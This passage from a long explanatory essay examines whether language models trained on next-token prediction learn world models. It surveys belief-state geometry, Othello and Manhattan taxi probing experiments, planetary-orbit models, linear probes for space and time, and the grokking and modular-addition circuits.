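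There may not even be any rooms. Suppose the clerk repeatedly tosses a coin, writing LR for heads and RL for tails. His strings have exactly the same probabilities as those of a walker who starts in the middle, so the same predictor is best for both. The best compression can capture the structure of a source, but it can't distinguish between two sources that produce the same strings with the same probabilities.

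A defender of Sutskever can answer that ordinary text is much richer. People who write about rooms also mention doors, floor plans and getting lost, and it is hard to think of a different world that would produce all the same text. That seems right, but whether a structure learned from that text would be *about* rooms is a separate question about grounding.

### Theorems and the systems they cover

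An ideal predictor that can't observe the room should keep a probability for each room, given the letters so far. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state. For the left, middle and right rooms, it is (½, ½, 0) after L, (0, ⅔, ⅓) after LR and (1, 0, 0) after LL. Almost by definition, a perfect predictor of the whole future must distinguish pasts that lead to different futures. Mathematicians have developed this into a general theory of what such a predictor must remember.

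In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers keep belief states. They wrote small programs that generate text while switching between hidden states, and trained small transformers to predict the next token of that text. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and for one of the programs the points form a fractal. A linear probe recovered this fractal from the residual stream.

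Another program wrote two random bits and then a third that was 1 if the first two differed. Whether the first bit is 0 or 1 doesn't help the model predict the second, but the model needs it to predict the third. The researchers found that the network kept such distinctions, although they had to combine information from several layers to read them.

This is good support for Sutskever's fourth premise in a world about as simple as the three rooms. The programs had at most five hidden states, and the networks could get close to the best possible loss. Neither is true of a language model trained on internet text. The experiment also relied mainly on probes, so it does not establish how the networks used the information.

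Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a stronger theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025), but about agents that pursue goals. A sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes illustrates the proof. An agent must push the door 100 times and choose between two goals: the door opens at most *k* times, or more than *k* times. A competent agent will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is small and switch to "at most *k*" when *k* reaches about 70. An observer who varies *k* can therefore estimate the door's probability of opening from the agent's choices. The same procedure works for every action in every situation, and the estimates become more accurate as the agent handles longer goals and fails less often.

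The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of situations, and that the agent can observe which one it is in and can get from any of them to any other. It also assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible on every goal up to a certain length. Richens and colleagues showed too that agents that optimize only for the immediate result need not have a model of the world.

Next-token prediction isn't a task of this kind, so the theorem doesn't prove Sutskever's conclusion. It may be more relevant to models that developers have since trained to do long tasks, though nobody has shown that these meet its conditions. The theorem also concerns the information in an agent's choices, not how the agent stores it, so a gigantic table of good choices would contain a world model in the same sense.

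### Text as a record of thoughts and events

In *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (New Savanna, 2024), William Benzon argues that Sutskever confuses the structure of the world with the structure of people's thoughts about it. People perceive the world, think about it in their own concepts and put some of those thoughts into words. A model trained on those words may approximate the concepts, but Benzon writes that it lacks the access to the world that people have.

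This must be partly right, because training rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. If most writers on a subject share a mistake, the model should predict the mistake. Benzon also points out that flat-earthers and astronomers contradict each other, though his argument doesn't depend on this.

Contradictions are less of a problem if a model can represent who is writing. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a language model can infer properties of a text's likely writer and use them to predict the next word. It can then predict that a text accusing NASA of lying will call the earth flat, while one explaining parallax will call it round. To predict both writers well, it helps to represent what each believes and what both would see through the same telescope. This still makes the model of the world a by-product of modelling people,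 which is close to what Benzon allows.

However, some text records events that don't depend on what the writer thinks. The AGI Friday post *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of a doctor's case notes on a bat farmer who comes in with a cough and then develops a fever. The doctor may have no idea what is wrong with him, but she writes down what happens, and a model that predicts many such notes accurately may need something like a theory of the disease. The doctor still chooses what to measure and which words to use, but believing a false theory doesn't change the thermometer reading. The distances to City 50337 were facts of this kind.

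Benzon is right that text passes through people's minds, but that does not mean the patterns in it are only about people. How much text captures about the world probably varies a good deal, from a lot in star catalogues and case notes to much less in descriptions of how to ride a bicycle.

### The gap between the ideal and the trained model

Sutskever's conclusion is about a model that predicts "well enough", but real training always stops short of the best possible prediction. If some piece of knowledge would raise the probability of the right token from ¼ to almost 1, but only one token in a million depends on it, learning it would reduce the loss by about 2 bits at that token and 0.000002 bits per token on average. The model might never learn it, especially if other improvements were easier to learn. Nobody knows the entropy of ordinary text, so nobody can tell from a model's loss how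 far its predictions are from the best possible.

Heuristics can account for much of a model's success at predicting tokens. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues that language models more likely learn "bags of heuristics" for this task than a model of the world. Quanta Magazine reports that one model learned to give nearly perfect directions around Manhattan without a coherent map of its streets. According to the summary of *LLMs show that perception doesn't reveal reality*, the computational psychologist Elan Barenholtz goes further and holds that a language model stores no facts and no model of the world, and simply feeds each word back in to produce the next. This is hard to reconcile with the editing experiments, in which changing some weights made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, unless "storing" a fact means keeping it as a readable record.

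Other critics argue that because a model is trained to predict the next token, it can contain only word statistics. Scott Alexander answers them in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published in February 2026. He writes that evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but a person solving a maths problem isn't thinking about sex. On one influential theory, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input, and few people conclude from this that humans don't really think.

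Alexander's example from a language model is how Claude predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Researchers at Anthropic found that the model represents its position in the line as a point on a twisting curve in six dimensions, and compares this position with the line width by what amounts to rotating the curve. The task is next-token prediction, but the model does it by counting characters instead of looking up which word usually comes before a break.

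This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks the training task rules out a world model. But if the task doesn't determine the mechanism, it doesn't guarantee a world model either. Alexander's further claim that the inside of an AI "probably looks like a world-model" needs evidence from trained models, and the line-break example is evidence of only one small skill.

### Sutton, LeCun and Marcus

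Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks language models learn from the wrong thing. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that a world model would predict what will happen, whereas language models "have the ability to predict what a person would say". Patel suggested that next-token prediction already consists of predicting what comes next and adjusting to the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, which is its own action and not the world's response to that action.

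That describes a chatbot writing an answer better than it describes pre-training, in which the next token may be another person's reply or the result of an experiment. Sutton has a stronger objection about what happens after training. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he says that once people are using a model, "the weights never change". Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with him, accepts that new text in the prompt changes the model's state. A language model can therefore keep track of a changing situation, but only within a conversation.

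Sutton also said that the field had no examples of a system that learned a model and then planned with it, though he expected someone to find a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero looks like one, since it learned its own model of Go and of Atari games and used it to search ahead. Javed narrowed the claim to models that are built from abstractions the system discovers for itself and that predict further ahead than the next moment. Under this narrower claim, the dispute is about what sort of model a system can run forward, and a low next-token loss does little to settle that.

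Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, left the company in November 2025 and founded AMI, which builds world models from data other than text. He told Wired that language models are becoming very good at writing code, but that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports this remark and his complaints that language models lack grounding and lasting memory and that the physical world is too chaotic for systems built around text. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that he had said before leaving Meta that scaling up language models would not be enough.

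LeCun's conclusion is compatible with a modest version of Sutskever's, because a model could represent cities, diseases and the plots of novels and still be very bad at predicting how a cup will fall. Sutskever has become less confident about scale. Transformer quotes him calling 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and saying it is now "back to the age of research again". He was talking there about how to make progress and did not withdraw his argument about prediction.

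The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus denies that language models have proper world models. His *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025) defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of things. A chess program has one, because it stores the position of every piece and updates it after each move. ChatGPT could correctly explain that a queen can't jump over a knight, then make that move in a game. OpenAI's o3 also made illegal moves, in one case after only four moves. Marcus argues that these models copied common openings and went wrong once the game left familiar positions, much as a table of moves fails when the walker's recent history doesn't determine which room the walker is in.

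Those games are a difficulty for Sutskever's argument because the internet contains many copies of the rules of chess and millions of games. If training on text reliably produced a model of whatever generated the text, chess should have been among the easy cases. But o3 is now an old model, and a broken rule could mean that a representation was missing, inaccurate or unused. Marcus also relies on the fact that nobody can point to a database inside a language model, but a representation can be stable and updatable without being a database. He himself makes a partial exception for a network trained on the board game Othello.

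By 2026 Marcus was putting more weight on planning. *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a Tufts University study that used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of blocks one at a time without putting a larger block on a smaller one. A system that combined a neural network with a conventional planner solved the three-block version 95 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the best purely neural model. It also solved 78 per cent of four-block puzzles that it had never seen, while the neural models solved none. These models were for controlling robots, so the result doesn't carry over directly to language models. The study still tests for the right ability, since anyone who can work through the puzzle in their head should be able to handle a fourth block.

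## Experiments with maps and board games

When a chatbot makes an illegal chess move, it is hard to tell whether it lost track of the pieces or never tracked them. Small models that learn only one game or one city can give clearer answers, because researchers know the true position after every move and can compare it with what they find inside the model.

### Reading an Othello board from a list of moves

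In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small eight-layer transformer trained to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the central four, which are filled at the start. A token such as C4 carried no information about colours, rules or neighbouring squares. An earlier study had found, from their moves alone, that models trained on chess games seemed to keep track of the board. Othello is simpler than chess but still has far too many possible games to memorise, and Li and colleagues looked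 for a representation of the board inside the model.

They trained one copy on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The first copy's preferred move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time, and the second's only 0.01 per cent. To test whether the model had memorised its games, they trained a third copy on data that excluded every game opening with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

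Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for an untrained network. A more flexible, two-layer probe got 1.7 per cent wrong for the model trained on random games and 9.4 per cent wrong for the championship model. The same kind of probe got about 26 per cent wrong on an untrained network, so most of the information must have come from the model's training rather than from the probe reconstructing the board from traces of the moves.

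To test whether the model used this board, they edited its internal state until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour, then let the model finish its calculation. They compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting an error for each legal move it missed and each illegal move it predicted. The model averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. In another thousand cases, they altered the board to a position that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The model can't have copied its answers for those positions from games in its training data.

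### Mine and yours

Because linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board in a nonlinear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, whereas the earlier probes had been trained to identify its colour. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with at most 75 per cent for "black", "white" and "empty".

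The difference comes down to a small piece of algebra. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. If 1 stands for black and −1 for white, the disc's colour is

*c* = *m* × *t*

A linear probe can only compute weighted sums, and no weighted sum of *m* and *t* gives their product. The model could therefore have a simple record of the board that a linear probe for black and white would miss. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that a linear probe for "my piece" works even on a one-layer version of the model.

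Nanda and colleagues could also change the model's representation of the board just by adding a direction to the residual stream. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

A person would update the board after each move, but a transformer would need a layer for each move to do this within a single run, and the model has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves. From about halfway through a game, it often worked out the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler rule may be enough late in the game, when most of the empty squares are legal moves. Editing the model's internal board still changed its late moves, so it probably uses both the board and a simpler rule at once.

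In 2024, researchers who examined the model's individual neurons found many rules that each apply only to a small part of the board. One neuron responds when a player has just taken A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This change is often right, but the neuron also responds when one of those discs is "mine", and later layers have to correct the mistake. The rule doesn't carry over to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. The researchers couldn't rule out that the model had also learned a general procedure, but their best guess was that the model adds up many separate heuristics.

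This makes it hard to accept the claim in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) that the Othello results are a sign that language models can represent complicated environments through "abstract, systematic reasoning". Someone who had to learn separately for every row how to trap discs would have missed something about the game. But together these local rules produce a nearly correct board, which the model uses to choose moves. Whether that amounts to understanding depends on the definition. Under Freeborn's, for example, compression counts toward understanding, and many local rules compress the game much less than one general rule would.

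### Testing the taxi model from outside

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used streets instead of a board in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and took starting points and destinations from records of taxi rides. Each training text listed a starting point, a destination, compass directions such as N, NE and E, and a token for the end of the ride, but didn't name the intersections along the way.

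They trained models on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with simulated traffic delays, and random walks from random starting points. Nearly 100 per cent of each model's preferred next turns were legal, and 96 to 99 per cent of its complete routes were valid. A linear probe could identify the taxi's current intersection at least 91 per cent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to explain why legal moves can be weak evidence. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, and play until the board is full. A program that ignores the game and picks a column at random will choose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because a column is rarely full. A score of 99 per cent therefore doesn't show that the program keeps track of anything.

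Their stricter standard applies to any world with a finite number of situations and fixed rules for moving between them. A model has recovered such a world if, for every situation *q* and every history *s* that leads to it,

continuations the model accepts after *s* = continuations the world allows from *q*

They count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1 per cent. A model would meet this standard exactly if its next-token predictions were always legal and included every legal option. But a model can be almost always right about the next token and still be very far from meeting the standard, as the Connect Four program shows.

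In the example of the walker in three rooms, the sequences LL and RRLL both leave him in the left room, so a model that tracks the room should accept the same continuations after either. LL and RR leave him in different rooms, so the model should accept some continuation after one but not the other. Vafa and colleagues turned each requirement into a test.

Their compression test has four steps:

1. Choose an intersection and a destination at random.
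2. Generate two different routes of equal length to that intersection.
3. Sample 30 continuations from the model after the first route.
4. Check whether the model also accepts all of them after the second.

A single rejection is enough to fail. The random-walk model scored 50 per cent, the shortest-path model 10 per cent, and the model trained with traffic delays 5 per cent.

The distinction test takes two different situations and looks for continuations that are legal in only one of them. The random-walk model identified almost all of these differences. The other two identified about a fifth to a quarter, and most of the distinctions they made were wrong.

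The random-walk model's compression score depends heavily on the choice of a 1 per cent limit. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the limit to one in a million, the score rose to 99 per cent, but the model then accepted so many illegal turns that it recognised only 11 per cent of the real differences. At a limit of one in ten thousand, it did fairly well on both tests, scoring 79 per cent on compression and recognising 97 per cent of the real differences.

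Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the model's routes. They asked the model for routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and fed these to a program that began with every intersection in its true place. The program drew the real street when a turn was legal and otherwise added an imaginary one, choosing the street that allowed as many of the following turns as possible. The map for the random-walk model was full of streets that crossed over others or ran in a different direction from their label. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the program produced a map much closer to the real one, so the model's errors weren't just occasional random mistakes. They concluded that their models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

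Finally, Vafa and colleagues forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's turn with the legal turn it considered least likely. The share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99 per cent to 66 when they replaced one turn in a hundred, and to 6 when they replaced one in ten. The random-walk model did far better, with 93 per cent valid routes when they replaced half of the turns and 51 per cent when they replaced three quarters. The shortest-path model, which failed after a few detours, is not the model whose map they printed in their main text.

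They also ran their tests on Li and colleagues' Othello models. The model trained on random games passed almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games scored 0 per cent on the compression test. When the researchers replaced one move in ten with another legal move at random, the championship model finished 5 per cent of its games without an illegal move, compared with 97 per cent for the random-game model.

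### Looking inside the taxi model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (September 2026) examined the internal workings of the random-walk model, and they have released their code so that others can repeat the analysis. Beckmann and Queloz had already argued that judging understanding in language models requires evidence about their internal mechanisms, so the result fits their general position.

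For each intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the model's internal states when the taxi was there and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave them one direction per intersection. They then located the taxi on new rides by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current state. This method was at least 90 per cent accurate for 99.6 per cent of intersections. The finding alone would not have settled much, because Vafa and colleagues' own probe had already located the taxi 99 per cent of the time in this model. Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the model used these positions and whether it represented the streets between them.

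To test use, they chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. They let the taxi arrive at X and then changed the internal state *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + 1.5 *u*(T) − 1.5 *u*(X)

where *u* is the direction for an intersection. If the model uses its record of the position, it should now choose the move that leads from T to the destination. In 200 trials it did so 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when they used random intersections and never without an edit.

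The evidence for streets is good but less complete. The researchers inserted the direction for an intersection into a neutral internal state, gave the model a legal move and looked for the intersection whose direction grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. In a second test, they trained probes to predict where each possible move would lead, using the model's internal state during ordinary rides. The probes were right 89.2 per cent of the time, even for intersections left out of their training.

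Three quarters is not a high accuracy for a street map. If errors were independent, someone who followed ten streets using the first test's top answers would get all ten right only about 7 per cent of the time. But that test puts the model in an artificial state, and the model tracks its position much better on real rides by using its records of recent positions. Erasing those records reduced the accuracy of the current position from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent on rides of about 30 moves, whereas removing the information about past moves hardly affected it.

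A separate mechanism, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model's success rate at reaching its most distant destinations fell from 94 to 23 per cent, though more than 99 per cent of its moves remained legal. They also found a direction in the model's internal state that controls how much the taxi wanders. The model normally imitates random walks, and its routes average 3.7 times the shortest possible length. Pushing its state along this direction reduced the average to 1.3 times, though slightly fewer rides ended at the destination. So the model can follow routes quite unlike those in its training data.

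### Why a model with a good map gets lost

For their map, Vafa and colleagues used trips between random pairs of intersections, which were typically 32 moves apart, compared with the usual 9 in training. The model reached its destination on 81 per cent of these trips and made an illegal turn on 8.5 per cent. More than half of the illegal turns came after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go, which was true of only 0.1 per cent of positions in ordinary rides.

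Beckmann and colleagues traced these errors to superposition. The model packs more than 4,500 intersection directions into a small part of its residual stream, where the angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees. The cosine of that angle is about 0.67, so a signal of strength *s* for the true intersection also gives a reading of about 0.67*s* for the neighbour. The lead over the neighbour is roughly

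*s* − 0.67*s* = 0.33*s*

When the model performs well, *s* is around 450 and the lead is about 150. In the worst failures, *s* fell to about 170 and the lead to about 56, roughly the size of the typical noise. A wrong intersection can then have the highest reading, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual location.

Many of these slips are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. If the model confuses two such intersections, its next turn is usually still legal, and its records of earlier positions can help correct the mistake.

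They give a similar explanation of the compression test. In 146 pairs of routes, they could read the same, correct intersection from the model's state at the end of both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination, the model passed 98 per cent of the time with nearby destinations but only 17 per cent with the most distant ones. A failure on this test may therefore mean that the model got lost later in a long continuation rather than failed to recognise the intersection.

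To test their explanation, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the true intersection after every move. The share of long trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the compression score rose from 52 to 69 per cent. When three quarters of the turns were replaced, the success rate rose from 63 to 72 per cent. These gains support the explanation, but many failures remained. Either weak position signals aren't the whole cause, or an edit at one layer can't fully repair them.

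### What each side has established

Decoding a map from a model, showing that the model uses it, and showing that the model navigates reliably are separate findings. Beckmann and colleagues measured all three on several models. The table's second column gives the share of intersections that they could decode at least 90 per cent of the time. The third gives the share for which changing the taxi's position inside the model worked in most trials. All figures are percentages.

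| Training routes | Map decoded | Map used | Long trips with only legal turns | Success with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7 | 14.9 | 71.7 | 0.0 |
| Shortest paths with traffic delays | 17.1 | 16.9 | 74.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walks | 99.6 | 94.0 | 91.5 | 63.1 |
| Random walks, smaller model | 99.7 | 88.5 | 96.7 | 77.5 |

The smaller random-walk model navigates better than the larger one, though its map is only about as good, so reliability depends on something besides the map.

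Beckmann and colleagues found little sign of a map in the models in the first two rows, which seems to support Vafa and colleagues. But Vafa and colleagues' probe located the taxi 91 per cent of the time in the shortest-path model, so that model must contain the information in some form. Perhaps another way of reading the model would find more, as happened with "mine" and "yours" in Othello.

Beckmann and colleagues make the stronger case about what is inside the random-walk model. Researchers could move the taxi to almost any intersection and get the right next turn, which wouldn't be possible if the model's map were incoherent. Vafa and colleagues' tests could still be sound, because they defined recovery of a world by the routes a model accepts, and the random-walk model fails by that definition whatever its internal map is like. A passenger crossing Manhattan during roadworks would care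 more about the failed detours than about the map. Vafa and colleagues went too far only if their conclusion is about the model's contents as well as its behaviour.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and some of the same researchers next asked whether a model that predicts planetary orbits has discovered gravity. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) introduces a test of how a model generalises from a small amount of new data. The researchers trained a transformer on the paths of planets, then fine-tuned it on a few examples where the correct output was the force on the planet. If the model had already organised what it learned around Newton's laws, it should have easily found the general pattern.

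The model predicted orbits very well, but its force predictions didn't follow Newton's law, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. When the researchers used a program to search for a formula that matched these predictions, the formula it found made no physical sense.

A simplified case shows how this is possible. If a planet moves at constant speed in a circle around its star, its position *x* relative to the star obeys

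*x*(next) = 2*c* *x*(now) − *x*(before)

The number *c* depends on how far round its orbit the planet travels between observations. A predictor can estimate *c* from the planet's earlier positions and then predict any such orbit perfectly. Newton's law only shows up when one compares different planets around the same star. For short intervals, 2 − 2*c* is proportional to 1/*r*³, where *r* is the distance from the star. A predictor that treats each orbit separately does not need this relationship.

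*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the failure as a gap between Kepler's geometry, which predicts how a planet will move, and Newton's account of why. The force didn't emerge in the orbit model even after training on 20 billion tokens, and the paper looks for the reason in the network's inductive biases, its built-in preferences for some solutions over others. More data of the same kind may not help if the simpler solution already predicts the data well.

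The orbit result challenges Sutskever's argument more strongly than the taxi result does. The taxi model had to learn the streets to predict legal turns, and apparently did, but the orbit model could predict the planets' motion without learning about gravity, and apparently did so. The taxi dispute is still a reason for some caution here, since a model may contain information that it fails to use in a particular test.

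### Places and dates in general language models

Models trained on ordinary text also contain information about geography and history. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for it in Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave the models the names of places, people and works such as songs and films, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. If *A* is the table of these internal states and *Y* the table of true coordinates or dates, their probe is the table of weights *W* that minimises

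‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

The first term measures the error, and the second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit noise in the data. The result is one direction each for latitude, longitude and time.

*More than Correlation* (2023) found that linear probes could also read the coordinates of cities in the United States, Britain, China and Japan from two other language models. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reused Gurnee and Tegmark's data to look for curves instead of straight lines. It found them in the smallest Llama 2 model for the release dates of about 29,500 works and the locations of about 17,400 American places.

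By themselves, these probes don't show that the models contain a usable map. Suppose a model had only a separate feature for each American state. A probe could learn each state's location from some of its cities and then place the other cities fairly well, even though the model wouldn't represent Texas as being next to Oklahoma. A probe can also recover some location information from an untrained network. When Beckmann and colleagues predicted the latitude of Manhattan's intersections from the taxi model's states, the probe explained 99 per cent of the variation, but it also explained 53 per cent in a network with random weights. They point out that they haven't shown that the taxi model uses these coordinates.

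Better evidence that a general model uses geography comes from its behaviour, as when GPT-3.5 worked out which city City 50337 was.

### How far the results carry over

The Othello and taxi experiments refute the claim that a network trained to predict the next token can only learn which tokens tend to follow which. They are weaker evidence that a large language model has a similar model of chess, and weaker still that it has one of medicine. The Othello network was trained only on Othello games, whereas a model trained on the internet has to divide its weights among millions of subjects and may gain little from keeping track of a chessboard.

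Training on random games and random walks also gave much better results than training on the purposeful moves of champions and drivers. The amount of data is probably part of the reason, since there were far fewer championship games than random ones. But it can't be the only reason, because Vafa and colleagues had over ten times as many routes with traffic delays as plain shortest paths, and the model trained on the larger set did no better on most of their tests. A random walk can include any street, while a sensible route leaves out most of the turns a driver could take but wouldn't. Ordinary text is purposeful too, although people also write down rules, explanations and descriptions of their mistakes, none of which appear in a list of moves.

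Larger models may do more than represent the current position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents the best future moves in some positions, and that its choice of move depends on those representations. That is closer to Andreas's orrery than to his map. But Leela receives the board directly and isn't a language model, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot could do the same from a list of moves.

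Vafa and colleagues also tested language models, using puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. They then gave it pairs of different clue sets, where both sets in a pair left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether further statements could still be true. Its answers were consistent for only 21 per cent of the pairs. GPT-4 is now an old model, and this test, like the taxi tests, can't distinguish a model that never worked out the possible arrangements from one that worked them out and then made a mistake with the next statement.

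Researchers would need to look inside a model to tell these apart, which is much harder when the model is large. Queloz and Beckmann describe large models as collections of parallel mechanisms that can substitute for one another, so removing one may not change the model's behavior even if the model normally relies on it. Researchers also lack a complete list of situations to check a large model against, whereas they had one for the intersections of Manhattan.

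## Arithmetic by general procedure and by rule of thumb

The whole numbers from 0 to 99 form 10,000 ordered pairs, and each pair has one correct sum, so researchers can test a language model on all of them. A child can find a sum by remembering it, counting on her fingers, carrying digits on paper, or making a rough guess and adjusting it. Arithmetic is therefore useful for studying how different processes can produce the same ability.

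### A network that generalised late

In arithmetic modulo 12, as on a clock, the numbers start again after 11, so 8 + 7 is 3. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete tables of this kind of arithmetic, mostly modulo 97. The transformers received each number as an unrelated symbol, so the input did not show that 3 comes after 2.

Researchers trained one network on half of the division table. It got nearly all of these examples right in under 1,000 training steps, but showed little ability on the other half until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of that half right. The researchers named this late success "grokking", after a science-fiction word for deep understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, someone discovered it by forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

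For most of that run, a tester who used only the training examples would have seen a perfect score from a network that had memorised them. With the formula *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the network only memorised, even when it had 95 per cent of the table. Power and colleagues found that weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, was especially helpful. On one task, it more than halved the number of examples the network needed compared with most other changes to the training.

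### Adding by turning round a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a one-layer transformer had learned in order to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got almost all the others right.

The network represents each number as an angle on a circle. In a version with the 12 numbers from 0 to 11, each step is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. These angles add up to 450°. A full turn of 360° leads back to 0, so the sum ends up at 90°, the position of 3.

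A network can't simply add angles, because it stores each one as a cosine and a sine. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

For 8 and 7, the first gives (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0, and the second gives (−0.87)(−0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1. The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90°.

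The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer, 3, scores 1, but 2 and 4 each score 0.87, so a little noise could make the network choose one of them. It therefore repeats the calculation on other circles, where each number is a bigger step from the last, and adds up the scores. Here is what happens for 8 + 7 with steps of 30, 90 and 150 degrees:

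| Possible answer | 30° steps | 90° steps | 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

On the circle with 90° steps, 3, 7 and 11 fall on the same point, and on the one with 150° steps, 8 and 10 fall close to 3. But the overlaps differ from circle to circle, so only 3 scores well on all three.

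Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles. Its predictions got clearly worse when the researchers removed any one of the circles, and improved when they removed everything else from its output. Replacing 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas didn't change its accuracy.

They could then trace how the procedure formed during training. At each stage, they removed the five circles' contribution and measured how much worse the network did on its training examples. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network was memorising and did not use the circles. Over the next 8,000 passes, it relied on the circles more and more, but its score on new pairs had not yet risen. That score jumped only afterwards, while weight decay was removing the memorised answers.

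The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one explanation of why a network switches from memorising to a general procedure, in which two circuits compete. Both the memorising circuit and the general one fit the training examples, but the general one does so with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. Vikrant Varma and colleagues used this account to predict that a network could go back to memorising if its training continued on too few examples, and confirmed the prediction.

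The delay isn't essential. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) deliberately produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in networks trained on arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues also found no delay when they gave their networks enough data. The question of understanding depends on which process the network ends up with, and here one short procedure replaced thousands of separate answers. Beckmann and Queloz use this circuit as an example of principled understanding, their highest tier.

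### Rules that each cover some of the numbers

These networks were trained on only one task. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four general language models, including two Llama 3 models, add, subtract, multiply and divide numbers up to about 1,000, and found something much less tidy.

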